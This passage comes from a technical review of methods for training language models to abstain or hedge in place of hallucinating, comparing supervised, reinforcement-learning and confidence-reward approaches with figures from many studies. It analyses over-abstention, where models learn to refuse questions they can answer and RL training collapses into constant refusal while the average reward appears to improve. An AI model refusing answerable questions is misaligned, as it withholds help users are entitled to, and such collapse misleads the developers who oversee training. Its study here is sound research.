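Yang and colleagues compared the model trained to abstain at τ = 0.1 with one trained on the same set after they had replaced the abstentions with correct answers. About a quarter of the examples in the altered set had answers the model could hardly have known. They tested both models on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly. The model trained to abstain scored 95.9%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 87.7%. Some drop from 100% was likely after any retraining, because they had excluded every question the original model got wrong, but this doesn't explain the eight-point gap between the two models.

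A plausible explanation is that the model learns the pattern of the examples rather than the facts in them. For example, a model fine-tuned on the true birthdays of a thousand obscure people can't use them to work out anyone else's birthday. But in every example, a question about an unfamiliar person is followed by an exact date, stated without hesitation. The model can apply that pattern to any other unfamiliar person, and the date will nearly always be wrong.

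*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) summarises other work from 2024 that supports this. Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinate more as they learn unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that training on poorly stored facts can make a model ignore details of the person or thing in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. FLAME showed that the standard objectives for both supervised fine-tuning and later training can encourage hallucination, and proposed alternatives for each stage that take factual accuracy into account.

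Newman and colleagues tested the same idea on long answers in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from reference documents, mostly Wikipedia, or from the model itself. They split the text into single claims and kept either those that a reference document supported or those that a probe predicted were true. The probe is a small classifier that bases its prediction on the model's internal state as the model processes a claim. If no claims survived, they trained the model to abstain.

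| Training text | True claims, biographies (Mistral 7B) | True claims, plot summaries (Llama 2 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 47.4% |
| Reference documents | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| Model's own text, checked against documents | 69.5% | 59.1% |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 59.2% |

For the plot summaries, training Llama 2 on accurate documents made it much less accurate. Training on the model's own text worked better in both cases. The case for the probe over the document check is weaker, since the probe did better by seven points on one task and by almost nothing on the other. The probe also depends on outside knowledge, because training it requires claims labelled against documents.

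The fine-tuned models also wrote much less. Mistral's biographies went from about 63 claims each to about 10, which works out to roughly 19 true claims before training and 8 after. Newman and colleagues matched the number of claims across the training texts, so length doesn't explain why one kind of text worked better than another, but it could explain some of the gain over the original model.

### A penalty for unsupported facts

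PRISM keeps training text from an outside source (its answers come from DeepSeek-V3) and changes the training objective instead:

L = L_SFT + λ L_comp

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which rewards the model for predicting the target text. L_comp is an auxiliary factual objective that penalises the model for overconfidence about doubtful facts in that text, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each sentence has a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), and also inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it relies on.

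For a factual token to which the model gives probability p, the penalty is the risk multiplied by −log(1 − p). It applies only if the token is the model's most likely token and would still be after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. For example, if the model gives the factual token 80% and the next most likely token 15%, a risk of 0.2 would cut the first to 64% and raise the second to 27%, so the penalty applies. A risk of 0.5 would cut the first to 40% and raise the second to 45%, so the penalty doesn't apply.

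At the maximum risk of 1, the cut reduces the target to zero, so the penalty never applies. Oddly, this means the least supported sentences can go unpenalized.

Xu and colleagues report better factual scores than ordinary fine-tuning gives, while general ability stays competitive. However, they found a trade-off between the two as they varied λ, and conclude that a small penalty works best. Their question-answering tests gave the model retrieved passages to read, so the results provide little evidence about how it answers from memory alone.

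### Over-abstention

A model that abstains on everything never hallucinates, so a fall in wrong answers means little without the number of right answers lost. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, measured both after using knowledge probing to train a range of models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. These are four of them, tested on trivia questions:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost per error avoided |
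|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5% → 46.6% | 40.8% → 13.2% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5% → 33.5% | 40.5% → 5.7% | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 64.3% | 22.0% → 6.9% | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 70.2% | 14.8% → 9.5% | 1.8 |

The last column, which I calculated from the reported figures, shows how much harm a wrong answer must do, relative to the good a right answer does, for the training to break even. For Gemma-2-2B, the training is worth doing if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. For Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong answer has to do almost twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Llama-3.1-8B probably had less to gain, because it made fewer errors to begin with and Meta had already trained the Llama 3 family to refuse.

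Altinisik and colleagues summarise the trade-off with two measures:

precision = C / (C + X)

recall = C / (C + R⁻)

C is the number of right answers, X the number of wrong answers, and R⁻ the number of questions that the model answered correctly before training and now refuses. After training, Qwen2.5-3B has a precision, C/(C + X), of 33.5/(33.5 + 5.7), or about 85%, but a recall, C/(C + R⁻), of only 33.5/(33.5 + 22.3), or 60%. Precision alone would make the training look very successful. Recall somewhat overstates the loss, though, because some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses.

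Counting R⁻ this way requires the model from before the training. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a test that needs only the trained model. The model gets each question twice, first with refusals allowed and then with refusals counted as wrong. If it refuses the first time and answers correctly the second, the refusal probably wasn't necessary.

### When the wording changes the answer

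Whether a question counts as "known" can depend on details unrelated to what the model knows. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question, including measuring the probability of the answer, asking the model how confident it is, and adding "none of the above" as an option.

They then made small changes to the questions, such as adding a typo or shuffling the options, and checked whether the labels stayed the same. For Mistral 7B, with labels based on the probability of the answer, 75% stayed the same after shuffling, but most of these were for questions that the model "knew". Of the questions labelled unknown in at least one of the two orders, only 28% were unknown in both. With typos, the figure was 55%.

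The methods also gave inconsistent results. In the worst case, two of them gave the same label to only 7% of questions, for the same model and prompts. Larger models didn't reliably do better.

Yang and colleagues count right answers over ten samples, which none of the six methods does. Averaging this way should remove some of the noise, but sampling one wording ten times doesn't measure how the model would answer another. A sensible precaution is to spread the samples over several wordings, then train on all of them with the same target.

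The trained models can be just as sensitive to format. Among questions it couldn't answer, the version with hedges abstained on 59% of open trivia questions but only 2.6% of multiple-choice exam questions. The exam questions also covered different subjects, but having options to choose from probably made guessing much easier.

Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding 284 multiple-choice questions to the training data. For the model trained on all ten samples, useful abstention rose from 9.5% to 79%. But over-abstention, where the model refuses questions it used to get right, rose from 4% to 45%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 34%.

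The user sees this failure as inconsistency across samples. The model gives a date when asked one way and says it doesn't know when asked another, and the user can't tell from either reply which to believe.

### Abstention as an opening phrase

Training responses that abstain nearly always do so from the first words. The model trains on questions followed by "I apologize" and questions followed by answers, but rarely on an answer that begins "The Eiffel Tower opened in" and then stops because the model lacks a reliable date. So it may learn when to open with an apology without learning to stop partway through an answer.

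There is some indirect evidence that a model can apologize without declining to answer. On the 1,000 easy questions, the model trained with τ = 0.1 used an abstention phrase in 80 answers, but only 41 of its 1,000 answers lacked the right fact. So at least 39 of the 80 apologies came with the correct answer. For the model trained on all ten samples, at least 56 of 94 did.

In another case, someone asked whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark. The trained model said that it couldn't answer, then added that there is no record of such a fear. Yang and colleagues count this as a flexible way to decline a doubtful question. It could equally be a memorised opening followed by much the same answer as before.

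This is the reverse of the case that matters most for snowballing, where the model has already started to answer. *Alignment for Honesty* doesn't test that case, because it lets the model write its answer from the first word. A direct test would use prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's answer for it. The tester would take questions on which the model normally abstains, prefill an opening such as "The tower opened in", and count how often the model stops or expresses doubt. Some runs should also prefill a complete false date. If the model abstains on nearly all of the questions when it writes the whole answer itself, but on almost none after a four-word prefill, the training has only taught it an opening phrase.

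## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining

Supervised training requires someone to decide in advance which questions a model should decline. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead decides how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are worth, and the model learns when to abstain by trial and error. If the points are chosen well, the best strategy is to answer when the chance of being right is high enough and abstain otherwise. But the model doesn't always learn this strategy, and sometimes it learns to abstain on every question.

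### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. As the last section showed, if a wrong answer loses c points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). Here c = t/(1 − t), so 1 + c = 1/(1 − t) and c/(1 + c) = t. Answering therefore has the higher expected score exactly when p is greater than t.

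| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading, so every guess is worthwhile.

The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the three rewards. For example, a developer might give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.5 for abstaining. Subtracting 0.5 from each and doubling the results gives +1, −3 and 0, so this scheme is equivalent to the t = 0.75 rule. In general, if right and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, a reward of r for abstaining sets the threshold at (1 + r)/2.

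### How GRPO uses the scores

Most of the studies below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

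Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A three-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The mean three-valued reward over this group is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so a right answer has an advantage of (1 + 0.25)/0.83, or about 1.51.

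| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Abstention (2) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions as much as falsehoods. The three-valued reward encourages abstaining on this question because the model gets it wrong on most attempts. If the group had contained six right answers and two abstentions, the abstentions would have scored below the mean, and training would have discouraged them.

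If all eight answers are abstentions, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that abstains on every question therefore gets no signal to stop. Eight wrong answers also receive equal rewards, so a model that never abstains can't learn that abstaining scores better than answering wrongly.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages don't depend on how much lower a wrong answer scores. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether a wrong answer scores nine points less than an abstention or a twentieth of a point less.

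### What the three-valued reward achieved

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the +1/0/−1 reward to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. These are the results on CRAG for Llama, which could read retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with permission to abstain | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning (supervised) | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
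| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with the three-valued reward instead of the right-or-wrong reward reduced right answers by 3.7 points and errors by 20.1 points, or about 0.2 right answers lost per error avoided. The ratio was similar for Qwen answering from memory, averaged over four benchmarks. The supervised abstention training in the last section lost more right answers per error avoided, although the tests differ.

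The trained Llama model also seems to abstain when it is appropriate to. On a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On grade-school maths problems, which it wasn't trained on, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 works best. This conclusion depends on their measure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so corresponds to t = 0.5. If a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 points per hundred questions, and the model trained with 0 scores −1.6. The threshold rule predicts this, since a reward of +0.5 sets t at 0.75.

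### Collapse into constant abstention

The same reward did worse when *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with no documents to read. After training, Llama abstained on 53.6% of the test questions. Qwen abstained on 83.0%, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical exam questions. Right and wrong answers earned +1 and −1. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

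| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining when the threshold is 0.25, and neither model did. With a threshold of 0.65, Granite abstained on every question, but it should have answered those it had more than a 65% chance of getting right. There were presumably some, since it got 47% right before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the middle rows are imprecise, but noise can't explain why Granite answered none.

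On open-ended maths problems, by contrast, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so almost no group contained an abstention to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning, on examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". This produced 35% right answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% abstentions. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. But reinforcement learning alone had given 66% right and 34% wrong, so adding the fine-tuning reduced right answers by 31 points and wrong answers by only 8.

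The most extreme case is in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026), a study of models that search Wikipedia before answering. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.05, so the best strategy was to answer whenever the chance of being right was above 5%. Qwen2.5-7B learned to get 49% of the questions right when refusing earned nothing, but it refused 99.9% of them when refusing earned 0.05.

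Zhang and colleagues prevented this by first improving the model, fine-tuning it on 5,000 worked searches by a stronger one. A refusal reward of 0.2 then led to only 24% refusals, and 0.8 led to 44%. They suggest that models drift towards refusing because refusing is much easier than a search with several steps.

The way GRPO calculates advantages probably contributes to excessive abstaining. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. In these groups abstaining always has a positive advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that advantage as large for a reward of 0.05 as for a reward of 1. Gao and colleagues found that such groups dominated the early signal about abstaining. They call the result an "abstention trap", in which the model stops trying to answer before it could have learned to answer more questions correctly.

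### Why the anchor doesn't hold

Developers usually add a KL anchor to keep the model from drifting too far from the original. This anchor penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model in training and the original model, so if the original answered most questions, the penalty should pull the model back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, an August 2026 analysis by Che, Yuan and colleagues, shows why this pull can disappear.

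Suppose the model answers with probability a and abstains otherwise. This probability comes from an internal score v, through the formula a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and training works by changing v. Two forces act on it:

push from the reward = a(1 − a) × g

pull from the anchor = a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v)

Here, g is the average gain from answering instead of abstaining, v₀ is the score before training, and β is the strength of the anchor. Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers 50% of the time, about 0.01 at 1%, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. The distance v₀ − v grows as this factor shrinks, but much too slowly to compensate for it. So the reward and the anchor lose their effect on the model at the same time.

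This explains why a collapsed model stays collapsed, but not how it collapses in the first place. Suppose a model gets half of a set of questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and that it earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 4.5 for an error. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so the best strategy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the rest. But if training moves the probability of answering for all questions together, the losses on the hard questions outweigh the gains on the easy ones, and the model becomes less likely to answer either kind. This wouldn't happen if training adjusted the probability separately for each question.

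The average reward starts well below zero and climbs towards zero as the model stops answering, so the collapse looks like progress to a developer watching that average.

Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using trivia questions. They had the model use its first token to choose whether to answer or refuse. On 500 held-out questions that it usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

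A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward was zero and the pull from the anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These runs used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's use of that division can't be the cause.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they haven't tested refusals in free text. The theorems don't fully cover a normal transformer, in which the same parameters control whether to answer and what to write. So the experiments show that collapse can happen this way, but not how often it does in practice.

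Their account does fit the uneven results of the three-valued reward. Before training, Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong when it had documents, so answering everything gained points on average. On Natural Questions, Llama got 39% right and 55% wrong, and Qwen got 23% right and 45% wrong. Qwen, which had the worst ratio of right to wrong answers before training, abstained the most afterward.

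GRPO also distorts training once a model rarely answers. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. Training then encourages answering when the model is right more than half the time, even if the developer set the threshold at 0.9. The same effect would raise a threshold of 0.05 to 0.5, which may partly explain what happened to the search model.

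### Rewards that depend on the question

Several methods try to prevent over-abstention by changing the reward for abstaining from one question to the next.

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of answers. If at least one answer is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns +1. Training has two stages. In the first, some of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward. Groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect under this reward, so the model can improve its answers before it learns to abstain. In the second stage, all the questions use the new reward.

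| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers than the three-valued reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones. It is therefore better if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and worse if it does more. On a set of biomedical questions, this threshold was higher, at about 3.4 times.

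KARL's reward favours answering because it counts abstaining as a mistake whenever at least one attempt in a group is right. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt will get at least one right answer in a group of eight 57% of the time. Like the τ = 0.1 threshold in supervised training, this reward suits a developer who cares more about avoiding missing answers than false ones.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-valued reward but then adds 1 − 2s to the computed advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of non-abstaining attempts that were right. The adjustment is negative if more than half of those attempts were right. In the worked group, two of the six non-abstaining attempts were right, so s is 1/3 and the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to 0.63. Adding the same amount to the reward instead would have changed the group's mean and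 standard deviation, lowering the advantage of a right answer from 1.51 to 1.35.

The evidence for TIAR is thin. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and similar problems. In their comparison of adjustment strengths, the adjusted version beat the plain three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and its accuracy was almost the same. Each result comes from one training run. The adjustment also has no effect on a group made up entirely of abstentions, so it can't help a model recover once it has collapsed into always abstaining.

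Pan and colleagues also describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) that lets the user state a threshold, t, with the question. A right answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds t.

For the search model, Zhang and colleagues set the reward for refusing from p, the model's success rate on each question before this training:

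refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called "courage", lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, answering is the better choice when p is above 0.5. At γ = 0.2, it is the better choice when p is above about 0.25. A further term lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises the reward when the model refuses less often. With γ = 0.2 and the fine-tuned starting model, the trained model answered 52.9% of all questions correctly, and 66.2% of its attempted answers were right. A fixed reward of 0.2 did slightly worse on both, at 48.8% and 64.9%. Trained from scratch, the model refused 25% of questions instead of collapsing.

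Gains like this aren't guaranteed. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared three models fine-tuned for abstention with their versions before that fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, one 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should decline, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered from the documents or its own knowledge. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this training moves models along the trade-off "rather than beyond it". The search model trained with γ = 0.2 did move slightly beyond it, compared with a model trained with a fixed reward.

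### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Someone else can then decide which answers to show. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If the model is right 70% of the time and says so, it earns 0.49 on average. If it claims to be certain, it earns 0.40.

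If an answer has probability p of being right, a model that honestly states this confidence earns p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty doesn't always favor that answer. Under it, a model that honestly states 50% confidence earns about −0.19 on average, so it would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns 0.

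Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
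|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model's stated confidence became much more accurate, and it gave almost as many right answers as before. On other datasets, the gap between confidence and accuracy still averaged 21 percentage points, which is large. The model also remained inconsistent across samples. When it gave different answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

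Che and colleagues propose a similar reward to fix collapse. A model that always answers can't drift towards abstaining, and the push on its stated confidence doesn't fade as confidence approaches zero. They also give correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 to the average reward, so there is little reward for improving on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. Doubling the weight on correctness raises this gain to 0.0101.

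The developer then applies the threshold only when the model is in use, and can change it without retraining. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered after applying the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% during training, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, the share answered ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%.

However, Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added classifier, so they haven't shown that the repair works when the model states its confidence in words. They cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than it follows the answer's correctness. Damani and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens. This probability was far too high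 because the model had usually settled on the answer in its reasoning and was then repeating it.

### Reasoning training can reduce abstention

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, usually with a right-or-wrong reward. This gives an abstention the same reward as a wrong answer, as the worked group shows. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, training with this reward reduced abstention almost to zero.

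*AbstentionBench* compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, and found that reasoning training made them worse at abstaining, even in maths and science, where it had made them more accurate. Letting one model, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but on problems with missing information, its abstention did not improve on one dataset and got worse on another.

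*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same gap between reasoning models and their instruction-tuned versions. The seven tested models reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they often identified the missing information early. A model may therefore identify a problem as unsolvable and still continue reasoning until it produces an answer. The paper proposes rewarding shorter reasoning, which improved abstention.

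These tests mostly use questions that lack information or have no answer, rather than questions about facts the model never learned. Reasoning also doesn't have to make a model guess, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on many SimpleQA questions. Reasoning before answering greatly reduced snowballing in the experiments described earlier, so it makes more sense for a developer to change the reward than to drop reasoning.

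### After a false sentence

All of these methods score a finished answer, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in it. In the Eiffel Tower example, a model that has written 1899 might stop there, add a second falsehood or retract the date. A grader that gives −1 to any answer containing a false statement scores all three the same, so training does not favor retracting the date over adding a second falsehood.

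A grader that scores only the final claim would give +1 to the answer with the retraction. But training can reward a retraction only if the model writes one, just as Granite couldn't learn to abstain on maths problems because it almost never did so. With confidence rewards, a model might state 10% confidence after its answer and be perfectly calibrated, while the answer still contains the false date and everything the model built on it.

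## Leaving out or hedging doubtful claims in a long answer

The rewards in the last section apply to a single decision, whether to answer or abstain. That suits a question about a birthday better than a request for a biography. A model may have learned that someone was an architect, have a reasonable estimate of when he was born and have no information about his family. Writing the biography will then introduce some false claims, but declining to write it will also withhold the true ones.

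Much of the doubt also appears only as the model writes. Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024), in *HALLUCANA*, give the example of a sentence claiming that King Charles was born in Buckingham Palace. After "born" the model could continue in many ways, but after "Buckingham" it can hardly write anything except "Palace". A few words therefore determine whether the sentence is true, but they are hard to identify from the model's probabilities alone, because a model may spread probability over many next words when several true continuations are possible.

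### Training on claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set out an early version of claim-level training:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt. They used ten short biographies per person.
2. Have another model split each answer into single claims.
3. Check each claim, either against Wikipedia or by turning it into a question, sampling 20 answers and measuring how often the most common one appears.
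4. Give the answer the average score of its claims.
5. Pair up the answers to the same prompt and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.
6. Train the model on these preference pairs.

The check by sampling needs no reference text but, like R-Tuning's entropy measure, it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

For the last step they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

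loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here, w is the preferred answer and l is the other. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as w becomes more probable relative to l.

Claims are checked one at a time, but the training pairs rank whole answers. If the preferred answer, w, has eight true claims and two false ones, training favours all ten. This answer also ranks above one with 12 true claims out of 20, although the longer answer gives the reader more true claims.

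These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in claims per answer:

| Training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical answers, true | Medical answers, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Pairs from the Wikipedia check | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Pairs from the sampling check | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

The model trained using the Wikipedia check wrote more true claims and fewer false ones, so it can't have learned only to leave things out. Training with the sampling check reduced the number of false claims in its biographies, but also removed some true ones.

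### Ten claims, kept, dropped or hedged

Suppose a model is writing about Stephen Sauvestre, the Eiffel Tower's architect, and could make ten claims, each with a probability of being true: he was French (0.98), was an architect (0.97), worked on the tower (0.95), designed its arches (0.90), was born in 1847 (0.80), studied in Paris (0.70), died in 1919 (0.60), designed a chocolate factory (0.50), won a medal (0.40) and had a brother who was an engineer (0.20). The claims and probabilities are only for illustration.

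If the probabilities are calibrated, they add up to the expected number of true claims. Precision here is the share of claims stated as fact that are true. The last column assumes that the claims are independent.

| Policy | Stated as fact (true / false) | Hedged (true / false) | Precision | Chance of no false statement of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten | 7.0 / 3.0 | none | 70% | 1% |
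| Drop those below 0.55 | 5.9 / 1.1 | none | 84% | 27% |
| Drop those below 0.75 | 4.6 / 0.4 | none | 92% | 65% |
| Hedge those below 0.75 | 4.6 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 92% | 65% |
| Hedge from 0.45 to 0.75, drop the rest | 4.6 / 0.4 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 92% | 65% |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 removes 1.3 true claims and 0.7 false ones. By the same rule as for whole answers, a threshold of 0.75 is right if the harm from a false claim is three times the benefit of a true one.

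Hedging keeps all seven true claims in the answer, but using the same hedge for everything below 0.75 covers claims that are anywhere from 20% to 70% likely to be true. The reader learns only that about half of them are wrong. The last policy is more useful because 60% of the claims it hedges are true, and it leaves out only 0.6 true claims, along with 1.4 false ones.

### Precision against informativeness

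The simplest way to get high precision is to write less. A model that said only that Sauvestre was French would have 98% precision.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that strongly favors leaving out doubtful claims. An answer gets 1 if a checking model finds support for every claim, and 0 otherwise. To encourage detail, the paper subtracts 0.2 from the reward for a bare answer, 0.1 for one with some extra information and nothing for a rich one. In the Sauvestre example, writing all ten claims gets about 0.01 on average. Writing the safest five gets 0.55 if they count as some extra information, and writing only the safest one gets 0.78.

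The trained models did write less. Multiplying the reported number of claims by the share that were true gives these averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Claims per answer | True per answer | False per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (answers from a document) | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact (open questions) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

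On the first two tests, where most claims were already true, the model lost about three true claims for every false one it avoided. On biographies, where most claims were false, it made more true claims after training. That gain may not be reliable, since a second version of the training left only 2.7 true claims per biography. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but this counts refusals as correct, and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the time.

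Wang and colleagues tried to make the answers longer again. When they rewarded answers that a judge rated as more informative than the original model's, the number of claims did not noticeably rise, possibly because the judge penalized the original answers for their many errors. Rewarding the number of claims directly increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward coverage of facts that the model can probably produce. ("Consistency" here means agreement between what the trained model writes and what the original model knew, which is none of the three meanings defined earlier.) They sample eight answers per question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones as a checklist. They also train a small model to score how likely any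 claim is to be true. The factual part of the reward is

κ × recall + γ × precision + μ × truthfulness

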